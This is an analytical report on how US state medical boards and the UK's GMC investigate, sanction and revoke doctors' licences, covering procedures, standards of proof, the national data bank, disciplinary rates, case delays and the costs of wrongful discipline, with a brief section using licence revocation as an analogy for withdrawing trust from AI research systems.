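# How medical boards discipline doctors and revoke licences, and what the record implies for withdrawing deference to AI researchers

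## How can a doctor lose a licence?

A medical board is the public body that licenses and disciplines doctors in a US state. Nobody may practise medicine in a state without a licence, and the board can later attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. Revocation is a final order that ends the doctor's right to practise, though many jurisdictions let the doctor petition for reinstatement later. In other countries, a medical council, college or order has similar powers.

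State medical boards license doctors in the United States, and there is no national licence. Oshel and Steinbrook (2024), in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 64 boards. Most states have one, and thirteen have two because they license M.D.s separately from D.O.s (osteopathic physicians, who have a different degree but are also full doctors). A doctor can hold licences in several states, and an order against one licence does not automatically cancel the others.

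### Boards, licences and hospital privileges

The Arizona Auditor General's *A Performance Audit and Sunset Review of the Arizona Medical Board* (2026) describes the state's board in unusual detail. By law, the governor appoints its twelve members for five-year terms. Eight must be practising doctors and four must be "public members", one of whom must be an experienced nurse. In February 2026 four of the doctors' seats were vacant, so the board had as many public members as doctors. The members meet periodically, while a staff of about 53 does the daily work and also serves the state's board for physician assistants. The money comes mostly from licence fees. The board oversaw nearly 33,000 licensed doctors.

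Other states choose members in much the same way. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023) describes governors or nominating committees picking from names that state medical organisations and others put forward. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, recommends that a quarter of members come from outside the profession.

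A licence differs from clinical privileges, which are a hospital's permission for a doctor to treat patients there. The term also covers membership of a hospital's medical staff and of an insurer's network, according to *Appendix A*, the glossary of the guidebook to the federal data bank (NPDB). A surgeon whose hospital withdraws her privileges keeps her licence and can look for work at another hospital or open an office, because only the board can bar her from practising throughout the state.

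Reporting duties connect hospital discipline to medical boards. The Arizona Legislature's *32-1451. Grounds for disciplinary action* requires a hospital's chief executive, medical director or chief of staff to tell the board when the hospital denies, revokes, suspends or limits a doctor's privileges because of the doctor's competence, conduct or health. They must also report a doctor who resigns while under investigation. The board must then alert other health care institutions in the state, without naming the hospital that made the report.

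### The path of a complaint

Arizona's board may act on three grounds: medical incompetence, unprofessional conduct, and a mental or physical condition that makes practice unsafe. The Arizona Legislature's *32-1401. Definitions* defines unprofessional conduct broadly, in 48 entries that range from sex with a current patient, any felony and malpractice that results in a death to signing a blank prescription form and keeping inadequate records. One entry covers discipline by another state for similar conduct, so a doctor disciplined in one state can be disciplined again in another.

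Suppose a patient complains that a doctor failed to diagnose her illness. According to the Arizona Auditor General, an intake officer should first check that the board has jurisdiction. If the complaint has no merit, the officer passes it to the executive director for dismissal. Otherwise, the officer notifies the doctor and patient that an investigation is opening, assigns an investigator and sets a priority level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is for sexual misconduct, drug or alcohol abuse and the most serious failures of care, such as inappropriate prescribing that ends in a death. A missed diagnosis is level 2. Level 3 is for matters unrelated to patient care, such as billing. Investigators use the levels to decide which cases to take first, but the levels had no deadlines during the period the auditors examined.

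The investigator asks the doctor for a response and, if necessary, issues subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents or testimony) for the medical records. If the recipient ignores a subpoena, the board can ask the state's Superior Court to enforce it. The auditors checked six complaints in which the board had issued a subpoena, and it had not asked the court to enforce it in any of them.

Because this complaint concerns the quality of care, the board also needs a medical opinion. It has its own medical consultants, but if they lack the expertise or the time, a coordinator looks for an outside doctor in the same specialty, who must attest to having no conflict of interest and is paid $450 per review. Once a consultant is satisfied that the evidence supports the investigator's report, a substantiated case goes to a staff committee made up of the executive director and deputy, the investigations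 manager, the chief medical consultant and the operations manager. The committee takes advice from the board's lawyer and drafts a recommendation. Everyone who has handled the file so far is an employee or a paid consultant. If the executive director dismisses a complaint, the board's members may never see it unless the patient asks in writing for the board to review it.

Cases that reach the board's members can end in dismissal, an order, or a formal hearing. Often the doctor first answers the board's questions in a formal interview. The board can impose most sanctions based on an interview, but it cannot revoke a licence that way. If the interview points to possible revocation, or to a suspension of more than twelve months, the statute requires the board to issue a formal complaint and order a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for a separate state office.

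The judge hears the evidence and recommends an outcome, and the board then decides. In a case that later reached the Arizona Court of Appeals (2019), the judge found that the state had not proved that the doctor gave eight patients substandard care, but faulted the doctor for failing to document conversations with several of them and recommended a decree of censure. The state can still argue its case after the judge's recommendation, and here it submitted its own motion to the board before the members met.

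This procedure has a constitutional basis. A doctor has a property interest in the licence, as the Arizona Court of Appeals (2002) put it. The state may not take that interest away without due process of law, and even a censure counts as a deprivation of it.

Who may decide these cases is also disputed. In June and August 2025 the auditors watched two committees of the Arizona board issue five reprimands, one of them with probation, although the law reserves such sanctions to the full board. The board replied that it had read the statute in good faith to mean that a committee that could hold the interview could also decide the outcome. It also pointed out that the doctors had agreed in writing to take part, but some of them learned only after signing that a committee would judge them. The board has since stopped using the committees. McIntosh and colleagues recommend that the full board approve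 every disciplinary order, partly to guard against sanctions that are too light.

In Arizona, one body opens the case, investigates it and makes the final decision. The UK splits these jobs. The General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the national register of doctors, investigates complaints and refers serious ones to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service. The GMC funds this service but does not decide its cases. A tribunal panel hears both sides and can impose conditions on a doctor, suspend the doctor or order "erasure" from the register, the British equivalent of revocation. Because the register is national, a struck-off doctor cannot resume practice by moving elsewhere in the UK.

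### From advisory letter to revocation

The measures open to the Arizona board run from a warning to the end of a career.

| Measure | What it involves | Discipline? | Formal hearing needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory letter | A warning over a minor breach, or over conduct that the evidence does not quite prove | No | No |
| Education order | Set courses of continuing medical education | No | No |
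| Letter of reprimand | Notice that the doctor's conduct broke the law, sometimes with monitoring | Yes | No |
| Decree of censure | Official action against the licence, sometimes with repayment of a patient's fees | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty | $1,000 to $10,000 for each violation | Yes | No |
| Probation | Permission to keep practising under conditions, though the terms may include a suspension of up to twelve months | Yes | No |
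| Longer suspension | A bar on practice for more than twelve months | Yes | Yes |
| Revocation | The end of the right to practise | Yes | Yes |

An advisory letter is not discipline, but it is public. When the board next chooses a sanction for the same doctor, it must consider every earlier action it took, including non-disciplinary ones such as advisory letters. The board can also settle a case by consent agreement, in which the doctor accepts limits on practice or a course of retraining without a formal interview.

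Probation is the hardest sanction to judge because its terms vary so widely. Oshel and Steinbrook do not count it as a serious disciplinary action, which they define as one that clearly affects a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocation, suspension, restriction or surrender under investigation. They exclude probation because they consider most of its conditions, such as requiring a chaperone at pelvic examinations, unenforceable in practice. That is a strong claim to make about fifty states, and probation in Arizona can include an actual suspension. However, the exclusion removes fewer cases than it might seem to, because a board can list up to five actions in one report to the federal data bank, and Oshel and Steinbrook count the report if any of them is serious. Their figures therefore still include a probation reported together with a suspension.

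A doctor can also surrender the licence voluntarily. This spares both sides a hearing, and it may look better than revocation to a doctor who expects to lose the case. In Arizona, the board may accept the surrender of an active licence only if the doctor admits in writing to being unable to practise safely, to unprofessional conduct or to another breach of the board's law or rules. The admission stops the doctor from later presenting the departure as an ordinary retirement.

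Unlike the measures so far, which come at the end of a case, interim suspension temporarily bars a doctor from practice before the case is decided. US boards call it summary or emergency suspension. The Arizona board may order one if it finds that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action". It must include that finding in the order and serve the doctor with the charges, and the doctor is then entitled to a formal hearing within sixty days. McIntosh and colleagues report that most boards have a similar power for cases of imminent danger, and urge boards to publish examples of the conduct that has led them to use it. Without this power, a doctor under investigation for harming patients could keep seeing patients until the final order.

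### How sure must the board be?

Medical boards use one of two standards of proof, which set how sure the members must be of a charge before they impose a sanction. Preponderance of the evidence means that the charge is more likely true than not, or above fifty percent. Clear and convincing evidence means that the charge is highly probable. Courts put no number on this second standard, but it is well above fifty percent and below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the members are about sixty percent sure after a hearing that a surgeon was grossly negligent, they can discipline him only if their board uses the preponderance standard.

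The choice comes down to how one weighs two kinds of error. Let $p$ be the probability that the charge is true, $M$ the harm done by leaving a guilty doctor in practice, and $W$ the harm done by disciplining an innocent one. Acting is the better bet when $pM > (1-p)W$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{W}{M+W}.$$

If wrongly ending a career ($W$) is as bad as missing a dangerous doctor ($M$), the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. If it is three times as bad, the threshold rises to three quarters. People who favour the higher standard emphasise that a doctor stands to lose livelihood, reputation and many years of training. People who favour the lower one emphasise that $M$ has to include the harm to every patient the doctor will go on to treat. Where a doctor may be killing patients, $M$ is so much larger than $W$ that the formula gives a threshold far below one half, but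 neither standard permits a final order on so little evidence. Interim suspension partly addresses this problem, because a temporary bar harms an innocent doctor less than a permanent one.

Many boards decide cases on the preponderance of the evidence, which British tribunals call the "balance of probabilities". The Arizona Legislature's *32-1451.04. Burden of proof* sets a higher standard, requiring the board to prove disciplinary cases by clear and convincing evidence, except those involving sexual conduct with patients. The rules in the Arizona Office of Administrative Hearings' *Motions/File Documents* make preponderance the default where no other law applies, so those cases appear to fall under the lower standard. The statute doesn't explain the exception, but presumably it exists because such cases often depend on one person's word against another's, and most would fail under the higher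 standard.

### The National Practitioner Data Bank

A board deciding on a sanction needs to know what the doctor has done elsewhere. Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) for this purpose, as a confidential federal file that opened in September 1990. The NPDB's *Chapter A* traces it to three statutes, the first of which was the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986.

The file contains only what insurers, state boards, hospitals and federal agencies report. Insurers report every malpractice payment they make on a practitioner's behalf, including settlements, so a payment entry does not prove fault. State boards report licence actions. Hospitals report adverse decisions on privileges only when they are based on competence or conduct that could harm patients, not on disputes over fees or advertising. Federal agencies report exclusions from Medicare and Medicaid and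 actions against a doctor's registration to prescribe controlled drugs.

Access to the NPDB's file is restricted. Hospitals must check it when they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards. State boards may check it but have no general duty to. Both can subscribe to a service that notifies them of a new report on a named doctor within one business day. Doctors can see their own entries, and a plaintiff's lawyer can query the file in limited circumstances, according to the NPDB. Researchers get the data without names. Patients cannot look up a doctor in the file, so they have to rely on the state board's website or on docinfo.org, a public FSMB site that shows licence histories and board discipline.

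### Deference to AI researchers

In this report, "AI researchers" are AI systems that do research, and deferring to them means acting on their research or safety judgements without people independently checking those judgements. Withdrawing deference means returning the decision to people or to another checked system. A revocable medical licence is a natural comparison because patients defer to doctors on similar terms. They cannot check each diagnosis, so they rely on an examination the doctor passed years ago and on a board that can revoke the licence. A laboratory that says it can always withdraw its trust from an AI system relies on the same kind of safeguard. It owes the system no hearing or other due process, so it could in principle act much faster than a board. It would still need someone to notice the failure, a record of earlier failures, a rule for how much evidence is enough,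 and a person with the authority to act.

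## How often do boards revoke licences, and is it too rarely?

US medical boards take serious disciplinary action against fewer than one licence in a thousand each year, and only some of those actions are revocations. The newest figures, which Public Citizen released in November 2026, cover 2023 to 2025. *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026) reported them in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Alaska, Ohio and Alabama had the highest rates and Indiana had the lowest. Georgia came 50th among the fifty states and the District of Columbia, as it has in every three-year average since 2019. Its board took an average of 13.3 serious actions a year among about 55,000 doctors, or one for every 4,100. To match Alaska's rate, it would have to take about 80 a year, six times as many.

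The 2021–2023 study by Oshel and Steinbrook gives a longer series of national totals, taken from the anonymised NPDB file. Its count of serious actions leaves out reprimands and probation.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious actions, all 64 boards | 1,489 | 1,391 | 1,493 | 1,235 | 1,289 | 1,250 | 1,196 |

The average for 2021–2023 was 1,245 actions a year, or 0.81 per 1,000 licensed doctors, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. If the 0.81 rate held for a 35-year career and no licence drew two actions, boards would act against about 28 of every 1,000 licences. At Ohio's rate for 2021–2023 (1.82) the figure would be about 64, and at Indiana's (0.17) about 6.

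The annual total fell by a fifth between 2019 and 2023, though some of the drop is probably due to late reporting. Boards must report an action within thirty days, and many don't. When Oshel and Steinbrook rechecked 2021 in a newer copy of the file, they found that eleven boards had added 100 reports, 26 of them from New York. The 2023 total comes from a copy dated March 2024, so late reports had only three months to arrive. If another hundred arrive, the 2023 total will match the one for 2021. The 2019 total hardly changed when rechecked, so the annual total would still be about 200 lower than before the pandemic. COVID-19 may have reduced complaints or made boards less able to act on them, but the study could not measure either effect.

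These rates are also per licence rather than per doctor. In 2024, 24 percent of US doctors held more than one licence, according to the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024*. A doctor licensed in three states counts three times in the denominator, and may also count three times in the numerator if one state's order prompts the other two to act. A state with many licence holders who never see patients there will tend to have a low rate, because its board has little to discipline them for.

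### Revocations

The definition of a serious action affects the figures more than any of this. According to FSMB figures in MDLinx's *Top disciplinary actions taken by medical boards*, boards put 764 doctors on probation and accepted 570 surrenders in 2017. Counting probation as serious, as Public Citizen used to do, would have raised that year's total of 1,489 by as much as half. In Public Citizen's ranking from around 2010, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *California lags behind most states in disciplining doctors, report finds*, California's board took 2.36 serious actions per 1,000 doctors. The rate for California's M.D. board in 2021–2023 is 0.73, but the two rates measure different things, so the difference is not evidence of a collapse in discipline.

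The broadest count includes actions of every kind, and the FSMB recorded 5,721 of these in 2009, according to I.M. Matters' *States' medical boards increased disciplinary actions in 2009* (2010). That is several times the number of serious actions in any recent year, mostly because it includes reprimands, fines, probation and other measures that let the doctor keep working.

Few of the serious actions are revocations, as one state's figures illustrate. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) published a breakdown of five years of sanctions by its State Board of Medicine. The last row of the table adds the number of serious actions against M.D.s that the board reported to the NPDB.

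| Pennsylvania | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocations | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Suspensions | 27 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Voluntary surrenders | 30 | 10 | 11 | 29 | 28 |
| Serious actions in the NPDB | 30 | 13 | 0 | – | – |

The board opened about 20,000 files in five years and revoked 17 licences. The state's figures do not separate doctors from other professions under the same board, so fewer than 17 of the licences may have belonged to doctors. Even if all of them did, that is 3.4 a year in a state with nearly 56,000 M.D.s, or about one in 16,000 each year.

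Revocations alone, however, are a poor measure of how many doctors a board removes, because surrenders outnumbered them by more than six to one and a doctor who surrenders a licence also stops practising in the state. Some of the surrenders may have had nothing to do with danger to patients. Other states may also revoke licences more freely than Pennsylvania, so I would not scale these numbers up to the whole country.

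### Why is Ohio's rate eleven times Indiana's?

Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to believe that doctors in Ohio are eleven times worse than doctors in neighbouring Indiana, and conclude that the boards account for the difference. Chance, differences in the amount of misconduct, and differences in reporting could also explain it.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out for large states. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, which is about 17 for the 290 serious actions Ohio took in three years and 4 for the 16 Indiana took. At the national rate, Indiana would have taken about 78.

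Ranks are less certain for small states. Alaska ranked fifteenth in 2021–2023 with 15 actions in three years. The same calculation puts its rate between about 0.67 and 1.13 per 1,000, a range that spans roughly tenth to twenty-eighth place. Its rise to first place in 2023–2025 may therefore mean very little. Six times Georgia's rate, applied to the roughly 5,500 doctors Alaska licensed in 2022, is eight to eleven orders a year, depending on which count of Georgia's doctors one uses, and Alaska's board had already issued eight in 2023.

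Some states may also have more misconduct to find, perhaps because they have more clinics that sell opioid prescriptions, more surgeons or more elderly doctors. I doubt that this explains much of the gap, because individual boards' numbers change faster than doctors' conduct could. Indiana's board took 22 serious actions in 2018 and 4 in 2021, and the Massachusetts board took 52 in 2020 and 18 in 2021.

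Comparing how different boards treat the same doctor would be better still, and one recent case comes close. Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton (2026), in *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors*, describe a dermatologist in Georgia who operated on a 13-year-old boy with enlarged breast tissue, a condition that goes away by itself in 80 percent of patients, and left him disfigured. North Carolina's board, where the doctor also held a licence, found that nobody should have performed the operation on a patient of that age and that the doctor had not adequately explained the risks to the family. He then inactivated his North Carolina licence. Tennessee's board had reprimanded him in a separate case in 2023 and ordered ethics training. Georgia's board, where he mainly practises, took no public action. The doctor's conduct can't explain the difference, though this is only one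 case and Georgia's board may have handled it privately.

The ranking's most serious weakness is its dependence on reporting, as Pennsylvania again shows. The state's M.D. board fell from 27th place in 2019–2021 to 52nd in 2021–2023 because it reported no serious actions in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook call the trend "particularly alarming". They checked the zero with the NPDB, which confirmed it and listed all of Pennsylvania's licensing boards as compliant with their reporting duties. Yet the Pennsylvania Department of State recorded 33 revocations, suspensions and surrenders that year. In 2021 and 2022, the NPDB's count of serious actions was a little under half of the state's own total, presumably because many of the state's cases involved other professions. Applying the same share to 2023 would give about sixteen serious actions against doctors. The board seems to have kept disciplining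 doctors without the reports reaching the NPDB. That would still be a failure, since other states rely on the NPDB, but a different one from failing to discipline dangerous doctors.

### The boards' reply

The FSMB has long objected to rankings of medical boards. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reported that the FSMB's president, Humayun Chaudhry, warned readers of the federation's summary for 2009 not to compare boards, because they have very different budgets, legal powers, staffing and independence from the rest of state government. I.M. Matters also listed differences in the standard of proof. The FSMB advised following each state over time instead.

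This is a good defence of the people who run a poorly funded board, but I find it much less persuasive as an answer to Public Citizen's main claim. If a board has too few investigators and must meet a high standard of proof, its members may be doing everything they can, but patients in that state still have less protection. The differences Chaudhry listed are mostly reasons why boards perform differently, which is what the ranking is meant to measure. His advice to follow each state over time doesn't help the low-ranked boards' case either, and Indiana's numbers look worse that way.

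Boards have responded differently to their rankings. Georgia's director, Jason Jones, did not dispute the latest ranking when Teegardin asked him about it, and said a staff shortage had contributed to a backlog of cases. Connecticut came 37th in 2017–2019, and Connecticut Public's *Ranking of Connecticut medical board's 'serious disciplinary actions' echoes members' concerns* (2021) found that some of the board's members already had similar concerns. The Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' press release *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients* (2023) presents the state's eighth place as evidence of leadership in patient safety.

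### How many actions would be enough?

A ranking shows that Indiana disciplines doctors at a lower rate than Ohio, but not whether Ohio's rate is too low or too high. Oshel and Steinbrook calculate that if every board had matched Ohio's rate, there would have been 2,803 serious actions in 2023 instead of 1,196. At Kentucky's 2017–2019 rate of 2.29 per 1,000, there would have been 3,527. Kentucky's rate was the highest that any large board has managed, but that makes it an arbitrary target, and Kentucky's own rate had fallen to 1.29 by 2021–2023. Oshel and Steinbrook concede that there is no evidence that even 2.29 would adequately protect the public.

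We don't know how many doctors are unfit to practise. If 1 percent are, or ten in every thousand, boards taking 0.81 actions per 1,000 doctors a year would need more than twelve years to deal with them all, even if they made no mistakes and no new cases appeared. If 0.1 percent are, they would need about fifteen months. Both percentages seem possible to me, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the national rate is too low.

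One way around this is to start with doctors someone has already raised concerns about, and check how many ever faced a board. Oshel and Steinbrook did this with three groups of doctors in the NPDB.

| Warning in the NPDB | Doctors | No board action of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more malpractice payments since 1990 | 9,837 | 75% |
| Hospital or similar body limited privileges for more than 30 days | 17,054 | 48.2% |
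| Peers judged the doctor an immediate threat to health or safety | 933 | 45.9% |

"No board action of any kind" means that the doctor never received even a reported reprimand. If anything, the comparison overstates how often boards responded to the warning, because it counts any action at any time, including one that came before the warning or had nothing to do with it.

### Repeated malpractice payments

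Malpractice payments are the weakest of these warnings, because insurers often settle claims to avoid the cost of a trial and some specialties attract far more claims than others. A busy obstetrician can face several claims over a long career without being a worse doctor than her colleagues.

A simple model helps to show how much luck could explain. Imagine a specialty in which all doctors are equally competent and each can expect $m$ payments over a career. If payments arrive independently, the chance of five or more is

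$$P(N \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}.$$

In a risky specialty where a doctor has a payment about once every twenty years, $m$ over thirty years is 1.5, and about 2 percent of equally good doctors will have five or more payments. In a specialty with one payment per century of practice, $m$ is 0.3 and the chance falls to about one in 60,000. Five payments are therefore much stronger evidence against a psychiatrist than against a neurosurgeon, but the figure of 9,837 doctors combines all specialties.

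A doctor's past payments help predict the next one, even after accounting for specialty. This would not be true if only specialty and luck mattered, as the model assumes. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) examined payments in the NPDB from 2005 to 2014. After adjustment for specialty and other characteristics, doctors with three payments had about three times the risk of another compared with doctors who had one, and roughly a quarter of those with three had another within two years. Specialty also mattered, and neurosurgeons had about four times the risk of psychiatrists. About 1 percent of doctors accounted for 32 percent of the paid claims.

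So something persistent about these doctors leads to repeated payments. It could be poor skill, but it could also be that they see more patients, take on harder cases or communicate badly when something goes wrong. I think repeated payments are a good reason for a board to investigate a doctor, but they are not enough to justify a sanction. The 75 percent figure also doesn't show how many of these doctors a board investigated and cleared.

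### Hospital sanctions

The hospital figures are harder to explain away. Other doctors, who usually knew the person and had access to the records, judged a colleague's work or conduct bad enough to restrict that colleague's work for more than a month. In almost half of these cases, no board has ever acted.

There are some innocent explanations. A board may have investigated and failed to meet its standard of proof, which can be higher than a hospital's. It may have sent a private warning that never reached the NPDB. The hospital may have been wrong or acted out of rivalry. Some doctors retired or died before a board could act, and some recent cases will still be open. Pennsylvania's missing reports suggest that a few boards may have acted without reporting it to the NPDB.

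I find the 933 doctors whose peers called them an immediate threat the hardest to reconcile with these explanations. If boards responded to the seriousness of a warning, they should have acted against a much larger share of these doctors than of all doctors with hospital sanctions. They acted against 54.1 percent of the 933, compared with 51.8 percent of all sanctioned doctors. Retirement, rivalry and slow reporting could explain why neither share is close to 100 percent, but they don't obviously explain why the two are so similar.

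The pattern is also old. In 2011 Public Citizen found 5,887 doctors with hospital sanctions and no board action, including 220 whom peers had judged an immediate threat (Common Dreams, 2011). One doctor in the study practised in Illinois, which had taken no disciplinary action even though one of the doctor's patients had suffered a major permanent injury and another a brain injury that caused quadriplegia. The 2024 percentages imply about 8,200 doctors with no board action and about 430 in the "immediate threat" group. The file is cumulative, so the totals would have grown even if boards had become somewhat better at following up.

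Sexual misconduct provides a further check, because the difficulty of a doctor's cases can't excuse it. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians Reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank for Sexual Misconduct* (AbuDagga, Wolfe and colleagues, 2016) covered reports from 2003 to 2013. About three quarters of the 1,039 doctors were in the study only because a board had disciplined them, so the full group can't show how often boards fail to act. For the remaining quarter, about 250 doctors, a hospital had sanctioned them or an insurer had paid a claim over sexual misconduct. Boards had not disciplined 70 percent of these doctors for it. Some boards may have recorded the offence under a vaguer heading, and some victims may have accepted a settlement and declined to testify. Even so, 70 percent is a large share for conduct that no board considers acceptable.

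I have a reservation about nearly all of this evidence because Oshel took part in both the rankings and the sexual misconduct study, and Public Citizen has campaigned for tougher boards for decades. The data come from a federal file that other researchers can use, and I have no particular reason to doubt the counts. But I would like to see the hospital comparison done by a group with no position on how tough boards should be.

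### How large is the shortfall?

These figures give a rough estimate of how much more discipline the warnings could justify. The roughly 8,200 doctors with a hospital sanction and no board action accumulated over about 33 years, or about 250 a year. If boards had taken one serious action against each of them, the recent national total would have been around 1,500 a year instead of 1,245, a rise of a fifth. Doctors with five or more malpractice payments and no board action would add at most another 220 or so a year, and fewer in practice, since some doctors are in both groups.

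Even if every one of these doctors deserved a sanction, the two kinds of warning would yield at most about 1,700 serious actions a year, far below the 2,803 that Ohio's rate would require. Ohio's rate is defensible as a national target only if there are many dangerous doctors about whom the NPDB holds neither kind of warning. There may well be, since some hospitals let doctors resign quietly and file nothing, but these data can't show how many.

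I think that boards act too rarely on hospital sanctions and that the evidence for this is fairly strong. Nobody knows whether the overall rate is too low by a fifth or by more than half.

### What does wrongful discipline cost?

Boards also investigate and sometimes punish doctors who have done nothing seriously wrong. A board that doubled its revocation rate by accepting weaker evidence would make this mistake more often.

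Most investigations involve doctors who are never sanctioned. According to Pennsylvania Department of State figures, the board opened about thirty files for every sanction it imposed between 2021 and 2025. Many of those complaints were no doubt trivial and closed quickly, but a doctor often doesn't know at the start whether a complaint will be one of them.

Some of the best evidence on how complaints affect doctors comes from a British survey, *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise of 7926 doctors in the UK* (Bourne et al., 2015). Of doctors with a current or recent complaint, 16.9 percent reported moderate or severe depression, compared with about 9.5 percent of those who had never had one. The first group was also about twice as likely to report thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Among doctors whose complaint had gone to the General Medical Council,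 26.3 percent reported moderate or severe depression.

Fewer than one in ten of the doctors invited completed the survey, and those with a bad experience had more reason to. Depression can also lead to mistakes, and therefore to complaints, so some of the causation may run the other way. *Doctors who commit suicide while under GMC fitness to practise investigation* (Horsfall, 2014), an internal review for the GMC, identified 28 doctors who died by suicide or suspected suicide between 2005 and 2013 with a case open. Causation is unclear here too, because many of them already had a mental illness or an addiction, which was sometimes the reason for the case. Nobody can say how many would have lived without the investigation, though it is hard to believe that none would have.

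Stricter discipline could also harm patients, for example if surgeons turn away high-risk patients because they fear a complaint. In the survey by Bourne and colleagues, most doctors said they had begun to practise defensively, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests, and almost half said they had avoided difficult patients or procedures. The survey relied on doctors' own accounts of their behaviour and did not measure what happened to their patients.

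UK employers also referred doctors from ethnic minorities to the regulator, the GMC, at more than twice the rate of white doctors, and the rate was also much higher for doctors who had qualified abroad. *Fair to refer?* (Atewologun and Kline, 2019), which the GMC commissioned, found that this was partly because managers avoided awkward conversations with doctors they saw as outsiders, so small problems went uncorrected until somebody made a formal referral. Some of these doctors had also received a poor introduction to the health service or worked in isolated posts with little support.

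A board that automatically disciplined every doctor an employer reported would pass on whatever bias the employer had. If it instead investigated each report promptly and judged the evidence for itself, it could catch more of the 8,200 without assuming that the hospital was right about all of them.

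## How long do cases take?

A serious case against a doctor commonly takes two or three years, and the doctor can usually keep seeing patients until it ends. The measure that matters for patients is exposure time, the time from the first warning about a doctor until a restriction takes effect. Harm often begins before the first warning, so a full case history has four intervals.

| Interval | What happens | Do official statistics cover it? |
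|---|---|---|
| First harm to first warning | Patients suffer before a nurse, colleague or patient speaks up | No |
| Warning to report | The hospital or clinic knows, but the board does not | No |
| Report to decision | The board investigates, brings charges and decides | Yes |
| Decision to effective restriction | The order reaches every place where the doctor works | Rarely |

Exposure time leaves out only the period before the first warning. Official statistics leave out much more, because a board usually starts counting when a complaint arrives and stops when it closes the case. If a hospital keeps quiet about a surgeon for five years and the board restricts him five months after hearing about it, the official figure is five months. The figures can also overstate how long patients were at risk. If a board suspends a doctor after two weeks but takes three years to reach a final order,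 the average includes the full three years, even though patients were protected for nearly all of that time.

Suppose a surgeon performs $v$ operations a year and injures an extra fraction $d$ of patients compared with a competent colleague. Over $E$ years, the surgeon causes $v \times d \times E$ extra injuries. With 250 operations a year and four extra injuries per hundred, that comes to about 5 in 180 days and 31 in 3.1 years, the average length of a prosecuted case in California.

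### Arizona's late complaints

Arizona's health boards are supposed to resolve complaints within 180 days, a limit set by the state's auditors. In its August 2026 audit, the Arizona Auditor General reported that the M.D. board missed that limit on 487 of the 625 complaints it closed in fiscal year 2024, or 78 percent. The slowest took 1,653 days. When that fiscal year ended on June 30, 2024, 1,214 complaints were still open, and 742 of them (61 percent) were more than 180 days old. The oldest had been open for 2,669 days, more than seven years.

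The audit's percentages are best treated as approximate because its counts do not fully agree. According to a footnote, the board both opened and closed 649 complaints in fiscal 2024, which is more than the 625 it supposedly closed in total that year.

Level 2, the board's middle priority class, accounted for 468 of the 487 late closures and 700 of the 742 overdue open complaints. Level 1, the most urgent class, accounted for 5 of the late closures and 23 of the overdue open complaints. The audit does not give the total number of complaints at each level, so these figures don't show whether the board handles the most dangerous cases faster or just has fewer of them. An intake officer also assigns the level before anyone has investigated, so a doctor who turns out to be dangerous can stay at level 2 for years because the first complaint looked ordinary.

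By March 2026 the board had given its investigators a formal deadline of 252 days, which is longer than the auditors allow for a whole case. Arizona's separate board for osteopathic physicians is also slow. It took more than 180 days to resolve 64 percent of the complaints it closed between March 2025 and February 2026, up from 53 percent in the previous five months, according to the Arizona Auditor General's *18-Month Follow-Up of Sunset Review Report 24-112* (2026).

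### Closed cases and open cases

Closed cases and open cases each give a distorted picture of how long a board takes. Figures for closed cases leave out unfinished cases. The Arizona board's backlog grew by 428 complaints in fiscal 2024, and any difficult cases among them will not affect the closed-case figures until the board resolves them. The figures can also make a board look slower in a year when it improves, because they include the old cases it has just cleared.

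A count of open cases has the opposite problem, because slow cases stay around to be counted. Imagine a board that finishes 90 of every 100 complaints in 60 days and takes 1,000 days over the other 10. Slow cases make up 10 percent of its closures. On any given day, however, the number of open cases of each kind is proportional to how many arrive and how long they last, so the share of slow ones is

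$$\frac{10 \times 1000}{10 \times 1000 + 90 \times 60} \approx 0.65.$$

The share of slow cases at the same board is 10 percent by one method and 65 percent by the other. A snapshot also measures cases before they close, so it doesn't show how much longer Arizona's 2,669-day complaint took. And it includes complaints too recent to be late, which is probably why a smaller share of open complaints than closed ones was late in Arizona.

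The Medical Board of California publishes figures for both finished and waiting complaints. The unit that screens new complaints took a median of 43 days on those it finished in fiscal 2025–26, according to the board's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). But of the 8,113 complaints still waiting in that unit on July 1, 2026, 56 percent had been there for more than six months. Following every complaint from a given year until it closes would avoid the distortions in both figures, but the results would take years.

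### Complaints that arrive during an investigation

One of the Arizona cases took 1,141 days. The first complaint alleged that a doctor had performed a medically unnecessary procedure without the patient's consent. Almost nine months later, a second complaint alleged that the same doctor had operated on a patient with a recent infection at the surgical site, had not explained the risks or obtained consent, and had provided poor care afterwards. Two more complaints arrived during the investigation. The board substantiated the allegations and issued a reprimand with probation, including restrictions on the doctor's practice. By then the case had been open for more than three years, and the doctor had practised without restriction throughout.

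If the board had decided the first complaint within 180 days, it would have done so before the second arrived. That might not have prevented the second operation. The Arizona Auditor General gives the dates when the board received complaints, not the dates of treatment, so some of the later complaints may concern patients the doctor had already treated by then. Even so, the case shows a practical problem with delay, because the board was still gathering evidence about one patient when complaints about others arrived.

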